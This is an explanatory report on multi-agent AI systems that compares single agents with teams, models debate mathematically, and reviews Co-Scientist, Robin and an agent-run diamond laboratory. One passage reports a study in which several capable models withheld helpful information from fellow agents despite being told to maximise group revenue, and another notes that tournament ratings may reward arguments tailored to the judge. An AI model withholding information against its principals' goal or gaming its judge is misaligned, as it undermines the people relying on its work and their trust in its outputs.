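Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the sequential team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other named things. This breadth helped where the single agent had explored too little, but it also led the team away from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team's reasoning contained the right answer but its final answer did not.

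Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from the same material. Then

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising $C$ can lose information about the answer but cannot create any. An agent that sees all of $C$ could also write the same messages and then decide exactly as the team does, so its lowest achievable error rate is never higher than the team's.

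The argument assumes that the agent can hold all of $C$ and use it perfectly. To test what happens when it can't, Tran and Kiela damaged the material that one model received. The single agent still did better than the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were replaced by random ones, but the team was clearly better when 70% were replaced. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what a web search returns, narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

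### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, first released in December 2025 and since revised. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team (independent workers, a centralised team, peers and a hybrid) on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All 260 configurations had the same tools and instructions. The table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored.

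| Task | Single agent | Independent workers | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On average, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%), because large gains and large losses cancelled out. The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one by one tended to cover each thinly.

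The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking the inventory and a third to the crafting. Delegating the first two jobs was pointless, because the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between the agents used up budget that the crafting needed. Two coding models working together also performed worse than one alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026).

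Kim and colleagues tried to match budgets, but the match was loose. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrids 44.3. The settings allowed a single agent 10 iterations, while three subagents could take 45 between them, at three each per round for up to five rounds. By the rule in *PACE*, the losses still count against the teams, which did worse despite having more turns. The gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the extra turns. But extra turns do not guarantee a gain, since the teams also had them in Minecraft and did not gain there.

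The study is also known for a threshold: teams bring falling returns, and then losses, once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to all their results. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. The position of that point is uncertain, because the 0.040 could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155. The downward slope was statistically significant at first ($p = 0.004$), but not after the researchers allowed for the fact that results from the same benchmark resemble one another ($p = 0.105$). They call saturation their most robust finding, yet the term they cite as surviving this correction only links high single-agent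 scores with high scores in general.

The threshold correctly predicted the direction of the result in 94% of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but it is only a rough guide. A single agent scored below 45% on command-line work, yet the centralised team did worse. Anthropic's 2026 models scored far above 45% alone on BrowseComp and still did better in teams, though the budgets were not matched.

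The full equation fits modestly, accounting for about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated $R^2$ = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the equation correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. When they applied it to three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid would do best for each, but another arrangement did better every time.

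### What the error amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent workers amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. It would be easy to conclude that independent workers get 17 times as many answers wrong. The figures actually come from execution traces, the step-by-step records of each run, and estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination. For finished tasks the researchers use a different ratio:

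$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{share of tasks the team fails}}{\text{share of tasks the single agent fails}}$$

They put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Across all six benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of tasks, centralised teams 53.7% and independent workers 63.0%, which is about 1.18 times the single-agent rate. In the fitted equation, trace-level amplification on its own had no significant relation to performance.

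The design also put independent workers at a disadvantage, because a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. The results therefore provide little evidence about a review in which several agents screen the same abstracts and the majority decides. They do suggest that someone has to compare the reports. Centralised teams left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, against 24.1% for independent workers, and contradicted themselves in 9.1%, against 16.8%.

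### When messages can add information

Agents that have all read the same material cannot tell one another anything new about it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states this formally. Let $X_{\text{shared}}$ be the evidence that every agent has, $X_1, \dots, X_K$ the evidence that each of $K$ agents holds privately, and $H$ the full record of their discussion. Then

$$I(Y; X_1, \dots, X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \quad \text{implies} \quad I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

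In words, if the private evidence adds nothing about the answer $Y$ beyond what everyone already has, then neither does the discussion. The result assumes that the agents get no feedback from an outside source, such as a search engine or a test program, during the discussion. It also covers only the information available to the agents, not how well they reason with it. A model can fail to use information in its own context, and discussion may help it do so. The result therefore does not prove that debate must do worse than voting, and only experiments can show which works better with the same number of tokens.

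The team also has to consider its agents' private evidence together. Suppose three agents each see one coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two of the coins doesn't help answer it, but knowing all three does. A lead agent that judged each report separately would find them all useless.

Giving agents different evidence helps only if they share it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by having five Llama 3.1 8B agents choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four criteria, which favoured the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favoured the right one, and each agent saw two of them.

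| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Debate among agents with partial evidence | 18.2% |
| Vote among five agents with partial evidence | 7.7% |
| Vote over 30 answers, with about as many tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |

Debate beat voting, which is consistent with the theory, but it did worse than guessing. All the agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. Most agents started with the wrong candidate, and an agent switched candidates only 4.4% of the time when the other four agreed with it. Replacing the other agents' messages with messages about unrelated questions made agents abandon the wrong candidate far more often and raised accuracy to 24.8%. The task was artificial and the model was small, so stronger models may share evidence better.

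Greater ability does not guarantee cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information that would have helped the others, even though they gained nothing by doing so. These models did better when given small incentives to share, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed through lack of skill. This supports briefs that require research subagents to return the evidence they found, including evidence against their conclusion.

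### When debate makes answers worse

In a debate, some agents correct their mistakes and others abandon correct answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models this with two numbers. In each round, an agent that is wrong becomes right with probability $a$, and an agent that is right becomes wrong with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents is right on average, one round changes that share by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b.$$

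The change is zero when $p$ equals

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A round of debate raises accuracy that is below $p^*$ and lowers accuracy that is above it. If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, an agent is three times as likely to be corrected when wrong as to be misled when right, and $p^*$ is 0.75. A group that starts at 0.6 gains 12 points from corrections and loses 6 from agents who are misled, so it rises to 0.66. A group that starts at 0.8 gains 6 and loses 8, so it falls to 0.78. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 0.75. An accurate group can therefore lose accuracy even when a wrong agent is more likely to be corrected than a right agent is to be misled, because the group has few wrong agents left to correct.

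The model assumes that $a$ and $b$ don't depend on how many colleagues are right, which may not hold in real debates. It also describes the average agent, not the group's final vote. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote without debate is right about 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the average agent after one round of debate. A vote after the debate adds less if the agents have copied one another. In the multiple-choice experiment with Llama, the debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. The agents' first answers are therefore worth keeping, because agreement before any discussion is stronger evidence than agreement after it.

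Debate is more likely to help when a reliable outside check can block bad changes. If a test blocks nine in ten changes from right to wrong and lets every correction through, $b$ in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and $p^*$ rises to about 0.97, so almost any group would gain from debate. A program's test suite might work this way, and so might opening a cited paper to see whether it contains the number in question. A comparison with a single agent would show that the debate itself helped only if that agent had access to the same check.

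### What this implies for deep research

Subagents in deep research usually read different documents, so their messages can give each other new information. Tran and Kiela's argument that a single agent loses nothing is also weaker when the documents don't fit in one context window. Web research should therefore be one of the better uses for a team, if the agents share what they find.

Kim and colleagues' web-browsing results only partly support this. Questions in their benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, require information from several websites. Independent agents scored 35% below a single agent, which fits the idea that findings are of little use until someone compares them. Agents that exchanged messages as peers did best, but they scored only 34.7%, compared with 31.8% for the single agent. A centralised team, which most resembles Anthropic's arrangement, scored barely higher than the single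 agent.

Three newer models gained more on the same benchmark:

| Model | Single agent | Centralised team | Peers | Independent workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 48% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 36% |

The best teams all reached 48% to 50%, so the weakest single agents gained the most, up to 14 points. But if the settings were the same as in the main experiment, the single agents again had fewer iterations than the teams. Sharing findings may help on web research, but the gains could also have come from extra searching. *PACE* doesn't settle this either, since only 62 of its 474 comparisons involved software or web browsing. Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K2.5 are another reason for caution, because most of the team's lead on BrowseComp disappeared once the single agent could clear its context window.

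Exchanging messages may also help less on the web because the agents cannot easily tell which findings are right. Kim and colleagues estimated how much the agents' uncertainty fell after they coordinated. A larger fall went with a larger advantage for the team on financial and office tasks (a correlation of 0.71), but there was no significant relation on web browsing. Company filings give figures that a lead agent can compare directly, whereas web pages may be vague or contradict each other.

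When a team seems worthwhile, it may be better to use the stronger model for the subagents than for the lead agent. Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models from the same company in centralised teams on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three companies, a weak lead agent with strong subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong lead agent with weak subagents. Anthropic's 2025 system did the opposite, using its larger model as the lead agent.

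Before deciding to use a team, a laboratory could test one agent with the same number of tokens as the team, a way to clear its context, and several attempts at each question, with the final answer chosen by vote. If the team still did better on questions like the laboratory's own, the gain would be much more likely to come from dividing the reading and sharing the findings. Kim and colleagues did not include this single-agent baseline.

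## How agents propose and rank scientific hypotheses

A new scientific hypothesis cannot be scored against a known answer, as a benchmark question can, until someone tests it. A laboratory can run only a few tests, so a system that proposes hypotheses also has to rank them. Google's Co-Scientist ranks them with a tournament in which agents debate which of two hypotheses is better. The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, February 2025) described the first version, and *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

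### Six agents and a supervisor

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, and can also add constraints, such as the methods a laboratory has available, or upload hundreds of earlier papers. Co-Scientist turns the goal into a list of criteria, for example that a hypothesis must be new and testable by experiment. Six kinds of agent then work from this list. In the preprint, they all run on the same model, Gemini 2.0, with different instructions.

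| Agent | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The goal, papers it finds on the web, feedback from earlier rounds | New hypotheses and proposals for testing them |
| Proximity | The goal and all the hypotheses so far | A map of which hypotheses resemble one another |
| Reflection | One hypothesis and the literature on it | A review of its correctness, novelty, quality and safety |
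| Ranking | Two hypotheses | A decision on which is better, with reasons |
| Evolution | The top-ranked hypotheses | Further hypotheses that combine, simplify or depart from them |
| Meta-review | All the reviews and tournament debates | Advice for the other agents and an overview for the scientist |

The generation agent produces ideas in several ways. It can summarise the literature and build on the summary, write out a debate between imaginary experts that ends in a refined hypothesis, or work through a chain of assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were all true.

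The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It first reviews each hypothesis quickly, without searching the web, to discard obviously flawed ones, and then reviews the rest again with a literature search. In its most detailed review, it splits a hypothesis into assumptions, splits those further, and judges each one separately. For example, the hypothesis that a blood-pressure drug would slow amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, assumes that the drug reaches the brain. If the drug doesn't, the hypothesis fails. A wrong dose in the proposed experiment is a smaller error that can be fixed in a later version. In another kind of review, the model simulates the proposed mechanism step by step. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes such models can predict scientific phenomena.

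The evolution agent enters its revisions in the tournament as new competitors instead of overwriting existing hypotheses, so a bad revision can't displace a good original. The meta-review agent looks for patterns across many reviews. In one example from the preprint, 90% of individual reviews mention that a proposed ALS drug may not cross from the blood into the brain. The meta-review agent turns this into a standing instruction to check the point in every later review. The system improves only by adding such text to its agents' prompts, without changing the underlying model.

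Co-Scientist's supervisor agent keeps a queue of tasks and gives each kind of agent a weight that determines how often it runs. From time to time, the supervisor checks how many hypotheses there are, how many reviews remain and how far the tournament has progressed, and compares how well new and revised ideas are performing. It then adjusts the weights or ends the run. Co-Scientist's agents work continuously, whereas Anthropic's 2025 lead agent had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the current system spends most of its computation on checking hypotheses and can consult databases of proteins and drug-like molecules as well as the web.

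### How the tournament works

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings, a method from chess. Before a match between hypotheses A and B, their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ give the expected score of A:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost. The constant $K$ sets how far one match can move a rating.

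Co-Scientist gives every new hypothesis a rating of 1200. Suppose it compares two new hypotheses about the cause of ALS, A and B, and $K$ is 32, a common value in chess. Their ratings are equal, so each has an expected score of 0.5. If the ranking agent prefers A, A's rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points to 1216, and B's falls to 1184. If A is then compared with a hypothesis rated 1400, A's expected score is about 0.26. A win would raise A's rating by 24 points and a loss would lower it by only 8, because a surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one.

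The agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through debates of several turns, which also reduces the effect of the order in which it reads them. It compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn, which takes less compute. It compares new and highly rated hypotheses more often, and it usually pairs similar ones. Two very different hypotheses may therefore rarely be compared directly, in which case their relative ratings depend mostly on comparisons with other hypotheses.

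Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of the hypotheses' quality. A hypothesis rated 1600 should beat one rated 1200 in about ten of eleven matches, but it could reach that rating even if every hypothesis in the pool were false.

### What a high rating shows

A high rating means that a hypothesis won arguments judged by a language model. The same model wrote the hypotheses, so its judgments may share their mistakes. Gottweis and colleagues therefore compared the ratings with known answers and expert opinions.

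To compare the ratings with known answers, the researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, used the tournament to rate its answers, and grouped them into bands of 50 rating points. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct. High ratings might simply be more common on easy questions, so the researchers also measured each question's difficulty by having Gemini 2.0 answer it 32 times.

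The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. It is unclear how much the tournament contributed, because the researchers did not compare it with a vote over Gemini's 32 answers. Voting takes less compute than a debate and often does as well. Unlike a research problem, an exam question may also be settled by facts the model has already learned.

Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from the later stages of a run also had higher ratings than those from the earlier stages. The later hypotheses may well have been better, but the agents that wrote them had received advice based on which arguments won earlier matches, so the higher ratings may partly reflect arguments tailored to the judge. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the ratings may favour qualities that scientists don't value.

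In a small comparison with experts, seven biomedical researchers set 15 problems and supplied their own best guesses at the answers. Co-Scientist's hypotheses received higher ratings in the tournament than both these guesses and the answers of five other models. The experts then ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 of the problems. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, slightly better than the 2.5 each system would have averaged if the experts had no preference. They rated its novelty at 3.64 out of 5 and its impact at 3.09. They did not rank their own guesses against the system's, so the only evidence that it beat them is the model's judgement.

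In a larger exercise, six cancer specialists from one institution read 78 proposals for using existing drugs against new cancers, after another oncologist had removed the implausible ones. The specialists mostly agreed that the proposals were sound on 15 criteria, including rigour and feasibility. Because of the earlier screening, their approval is weak evidence of the quality of the system's unfiltered output.

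### Drugs for leukaemia

Laboratory tests give better evidence because their results do not depend on how persuasively a hypothesis is argued. The goal of the first test was to find drugs developed for other purposes that would stop the growth of cancer cells in acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer.

Oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates, based on how the drugs act and what biologists know about leukaemia. Some research already supported these uses. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, halved the cells' viability at a very low concentration of 7 nanomolar.

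The researchers then asked for candidates that nobody had tried against this leukaemia. The experts chose the three highest-ranked candidates with no earlier laboratory or clinical data for the disease. Nanvuranlat and leflunomide failed. KIRA6 worked in three types of leukaemia cell, though unevenly, with halving doses of 13, 517 and 817 nanomolar. In its own review, Co-Scientist rated the KIRA6 idea moderately novel, because other researchers had already explored the drug's target in this leukaemia with different compounds.

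Three successes out of five and one out of three are encouraging results for so few experiments. But Gottweis and colleagues report no tests of low-ranked or randomly chosen drugs, so the results do not measure the value of the ranking. The first-round result also depended on the oncologists, who turned down 25 of the 30 candidates. The version in *Nature* adds drug combinations that looked promising in cell experiments, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, and none of these candidates has been through the large clinical trials that approval for leukaemia would require.

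### Targets for liver fibrosis

The second test did include a comparison, though a very small one. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford asked Co-Scientist how epigenomic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, contribute to liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue that can end in liver failure. Peltz said in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) that the team used a single, carefully prepared prompt. The prompt named the area of biology and the experimental method, so the scientists had already narrowed the search considerably.

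Experts chose three of the 15 top-ranked hypotheses. In the full study, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested drugs against the three targets the system had suggested, using tiny clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. Peltz picked two more targets himself after reading the literature.

| Target | Chosen by | Result |
|---|---|---|
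| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat, a cancer drug, reduced fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | All three drugs tested reduced fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction |

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked, and neither of the scientist's two did. With only five targets, chance could easily produce this result. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who picked them, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. The comparison also involves only one scientist on one occasion.

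Co-Scientist's suggestion of vorinostat for liver fibrosis was not entirely original. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had previously considered the drug as a treatment for the disease, yet they also cite earlier work in which it made the cells that produce scar tissue less active and reduced fibrosis in rodents. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in a medical database. Seven mentioned vorinostat, and only two of those had tested it directly. Co-Scientist had picked out a published idea that the field had largely ignored, which is still useful to a laboratory.

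The team added each drug at the same time as the chemical that causes scarring, so the experiment tested whether the drugs prevent fibrosis. Patients usually see a doctor after scars have formed. Peltz's laboratory has since begun testing whether vorinostat can reverse established fibrosis. The cell clusters also lack immune cells, which are important in many liver diseases.

### How genetic elements spread between bacteria

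The third test attracted the most attention and criticism. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), pieces of DNA in bacterial chromosomes that can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. cf-PICIs depend on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to move to another cell. A phage particle consists of a capsid, a shell that holds DNA, and often a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages infect only one species or a few strains, so it was puzzling that identical cf-PICIs turned up in several species.

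The Imperial team had found the explanation but not yet published it when Google offered them Co-Scientist. Penadés says in Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that they deliberately gave it a question they had already answered. After two days it returned five ranked topics. The first was that cf-PICI capsids might interact with the tails of a broad range of phages, which matched the team's main finding. The other four were about how the elements integrate into a genome or enter a cell, the role of phages and the environment, and other routes of transfer. The team did not have to choose which ideas to test, because they had already done the experiments.

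BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that Penadés had given the system a short prompt. Gottweis and colleagues describe the input as a one-page document with some background and two research papers, one of them the paper by Penadés's team on the discovery of cf-PICIs.

That paper contained most of the answer. *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023) had shown that cf-PICIs build their own capsids and pack their own DNA into them. Related elements have to take their capsids from a phage, but cf-PICIs need only its tail. Biologists also knew that the tail largely decides which bacteria a particle can enter. Anyone who puts these two facts together can ask whether cf-PICIs reach new species by using different tails. The wording of the question also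 helped, because it contrasted the wide spread of cf-PICIs with the narrower spread of related elements, and the supplied paper was about the feature that sets cf-PICIs apart.

He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, found that bacteria release cf-PICI capsids without tails. The capsids can then pick up loose tails from phages that infect other species, and the tail determines which bacteria receive the DNA. The researchers showed this by growing tailless capsids in one species and mixing them with phage tails from another. Co-Scientist's top suggestion, as the preprint summarises it, includes the variety of tails but not the release of tailless capsids.

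Even the idea that the tails vary may not have been new. He and colleagues write that, after finding cf-PICIs in many hosts, they had hypothesised that the capsids might join tails from phages other than the one that activates them. They do not say whether they had published this idea before the test. If they had, Co-Scientist could have found it on the web instead of inferring it.

Critics pointed to the 2023 paper. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Google's AI co-scientist solved a 10-year superbug problem in two days* called the story "yet another AI lie" and quoted a passage from *New Scientist* about the earlier publication. Penadés accepts that the pieces had all been published separately, but credits the system with putting them together. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) go further in the abstract of their own paper on the test, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a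 novel mechanism of gene transfer*, and call AI a potential "creative engine". They add that some of the other four hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

The critics are right that the headlines overstated the achievement. The decade of work included the discovery of cf-PICIs, which Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* dates to 2023, and the proof of how they spread. Co-Scientist was given the discovery as input and did not attempt the proof. But "lie" is too strong, because the confirmed mechanism was not public and Co-Scientist ranked the right explanation above four plausible alternatives. Dolan reports that other leading models failed to produce it, and suggests that Co-Scientist benefited from not sharing the researchers' early assumptions. Co-Scientist most likely made a short, correct inference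 from well-chosen material. We can't tell how often it would do the same on an unsolved problem from a single question chosen and marked by people who knew the answer.

### Judging whether an idea is new

New ideas are hard to tell from recalled ones, and this affects every hypothesis the system produces because its agents also have to judge novelty. The reflection agent judges it by searching for earlier work, but reads only papers that are free to access. It can therefore mistake an existing idea for a new one when the paper containing it is behind a paywall, or when the agent wrongly dismisses that paper as irrelevant.

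Scientists often don't publish failed experiments, which causes a related problem. A hypothesis may look untested in the literature even if several laboratories have already tried it without success. Gottweis and colleagues note that experienced researchers often know about such failures and use that knowledge to decide what to pursue.

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper with an editorial titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*. The same issue included Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that also analyses experimental data. Both teams stress that a scientist stays involved throughout. Peltz argues that the output is most valuable to specialists because they can best assess it. This limits how much the system can help scientists entering an unfamiliar field, where they would especially welcome new ideas.

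Generating hypotheses has become much cheaper than testing them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders. A laboratory that can afford five experiments gains little from a list of 300 hypotheses unless they are ranked reliably. The evidence that agents can rank hypotheses reliably is still weaker than the evidence that they can generate some good ones.

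Access to Co-Scientist widened in May 2026. Google DeepMind said it would gradually roll out Hypothesis Generation, an experimental tool built on the system, and individual researchers can register their interest. The tool is part of a collection described in Google's *Gemini for Science*. Some organisations, including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer Crop Science and the US National Laboratories, have previewed an enterprise version. Co-Scientist screens research goals for potential misuse, and Google DeepMind holds users responsible for any decision they base on its output.

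## How agents run experiments and interpret the results

Agents can now do most steps in the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, but the steps that people still do vary by system. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose agents read papers and analyse data while people do the laboratory experiments. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent also controls the instrument, in a laboratory that studies defects in diamond.

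| Step | Robin | Diamond laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | People name a disease | People describe the apparatus and the kind of question they want, and agents choose the question |
| Propose hypotheses | Agents | Agents |
| Choose what to test | People, from the agents' ranking | Agents |
| Carry out the experiment | People | An agent, on apparatus that people built and within limits they set |
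| Analyse the data | An agent, after people specify the type of analysis | Agents |
| Revise the hypothesis or test | Agents | Agents |
| Decide when to stop | People | Agents |

### Robin's search for an eye drug

Robin combines three agents. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer reports on it, and Finch writes and runs code to analyse experimental results. According to Nature Asia, the system used OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Both models are well behind today's.

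The developers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness in developed countries. Robin used 151 papers to propose ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model compared these proposals in pairs, much as in Co-Scientist's tournament. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells at the back of the eye that engulfs and digests waste from the light-sensitive cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that increase this engulfing, called phagocytosis. It then reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drug candidates, which were ranked in a second tournament.

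Human researchers then tested the top five candidates, according to the preprint, but *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at ten. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the researchers instead used beads that were easier to obtain and that glow once swallowed. They gave the cells a drug for one hour and then the beads for three, and an instrument measured each cell's glow. A scientist uploaded the readings and told Robin what type of analysis to run.

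Before Finch could compare the drugs, it had to decide which readings came from single, living cells. Human analysts differ on such choices, and Finch can also reach different results from the same data and prompt. Robin can therefore start ten separate analyses and look for conclusions that most of them share.

In the first round, a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin recommended measuring how the compound changed the cells' gene activity. Researchers ran that experiment, and Finch found that the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells export fats, had tripled. Robin also used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The most effective was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Like Y-27632, it blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase.

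Finch and a human analyst agreed that ripasudil increases phagocytosis, but their estimates of the effect differed widely. In the preprint, Finch found a 7.5-fold increase and the human analyst a 1.75-fold increase. The later article in *Nature* gives 1.89-fold, according to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Combining ten analyses reduces random variation but can't remove an error they all share. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on prompts written by experts in the field.

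Ripasudil is still only a candidate treatment. The preprint shows it makes cells in a dish swallow more beads within a few hours, and the *Nature* article adds a test in primary human cells. These experiments do not show whether the drug helps a diseased eye clear real waste, or whether clearing more waste would slow vision loss. Even a fair comparison with Y-27632 would need more doses and longer exposure. Both *Nature* papers say their drug candidates still need preclinical and clinical testing.

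The idea also built closely on earlier work. One paper in Robin's literature search had already shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in retinal cells that do it poorly, and other researchers had suggested Rho kinase inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. In a commentary in *Nature*, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed that the confirmed hypotheses from both Robin and Co-Scientist mostly recombine published facts. Robin's suggestion of KL001, an experimental drug that acts on the cells' daily rhythm, may be more original, since Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to increase phagocytosis in this way.

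The *Nature* article estimates that Robin cuts the intellectual work of one research cycle, excluding the physical experiments, from roughly 900 human hours to less than two. The whole project, from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper, took two and a half months.

### Agents in charge of a diamond laboratory

Mansouri and colleagues, at the Institute of Science Tokyo, divided research among six kinds of agent. Proposers suggested questions. An investigator, acting as head of the laboratory, accepted or rejected them and developed the theory. A computational researcher checked the mathematics, an experimentalist operated the instrument, a manager passed documents between agents, and reviewers read the final manuscript. A separate safety agent had to approve the experiment. The experimentalist ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the investigator judged its measurements using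 OpenAI's GPT-6.

Agents could stop one another's work at several points. Over about 30 hours, the investigator rejected 75 proposals and accepted none from the first 17 batches. Some repeated known results, and others were illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. Although the proposers could not see one another's proposals, 52 of their 56 fresh ones came from a set of recurring ideas. After the manager excluded those ideas, the next nine proposals explored seven new directions. The investigator finally accepted a question that came from revising a proposal it had rejected.

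That question concerned electrons at defects in diamond. Each defect has a spin, a quantum property that makes it behave somewhat like a small magnet. Microwave pulses rotate the spins, and the light they give off under a laser reveals their average state. Each spin responds slightly differently to a pulse, and the exact mixture of responses is unknown. The agents asked how many calibration measurements they would need to predict the average response to every sequence of up to $L$ pulses that differ only in phase, meaning where each wave is in its cycle.

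The proposal showed that $8L^2 + 6L + 1$ measurements would be enough. The investigator then proved that the exact minimum is $L^2 + 1$, which is 10 instead of 91 for sequences of up to three pulses. The predicted signal for a new sequence $w$ is a weighted sum of the calibration results:

$$\hat{\mu}(w) = \sum_{j=1}^{L^2+1} h_j(w)\,\hat{\mu}(b_j)$$

Here $\hat{\mu}(b_j)$ is the average signal for calibration sequence $b_j$, and the weights $h_j(w)$ come from the theory and add up to 1. With fewer measurements, two different collections of spins could give the same calibration results but respond differently to a new sequence.

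The proof assumes that each spin's pulse error stays the same throughout a sequence. The computational researcher checked the proof's symbolic calculations and tested what happens when this assumption fails. In a six-pulse test, the prediction error stayed around the level of measurement noise as long as hidden rotations between pulses were about 1.2 degrees or less.

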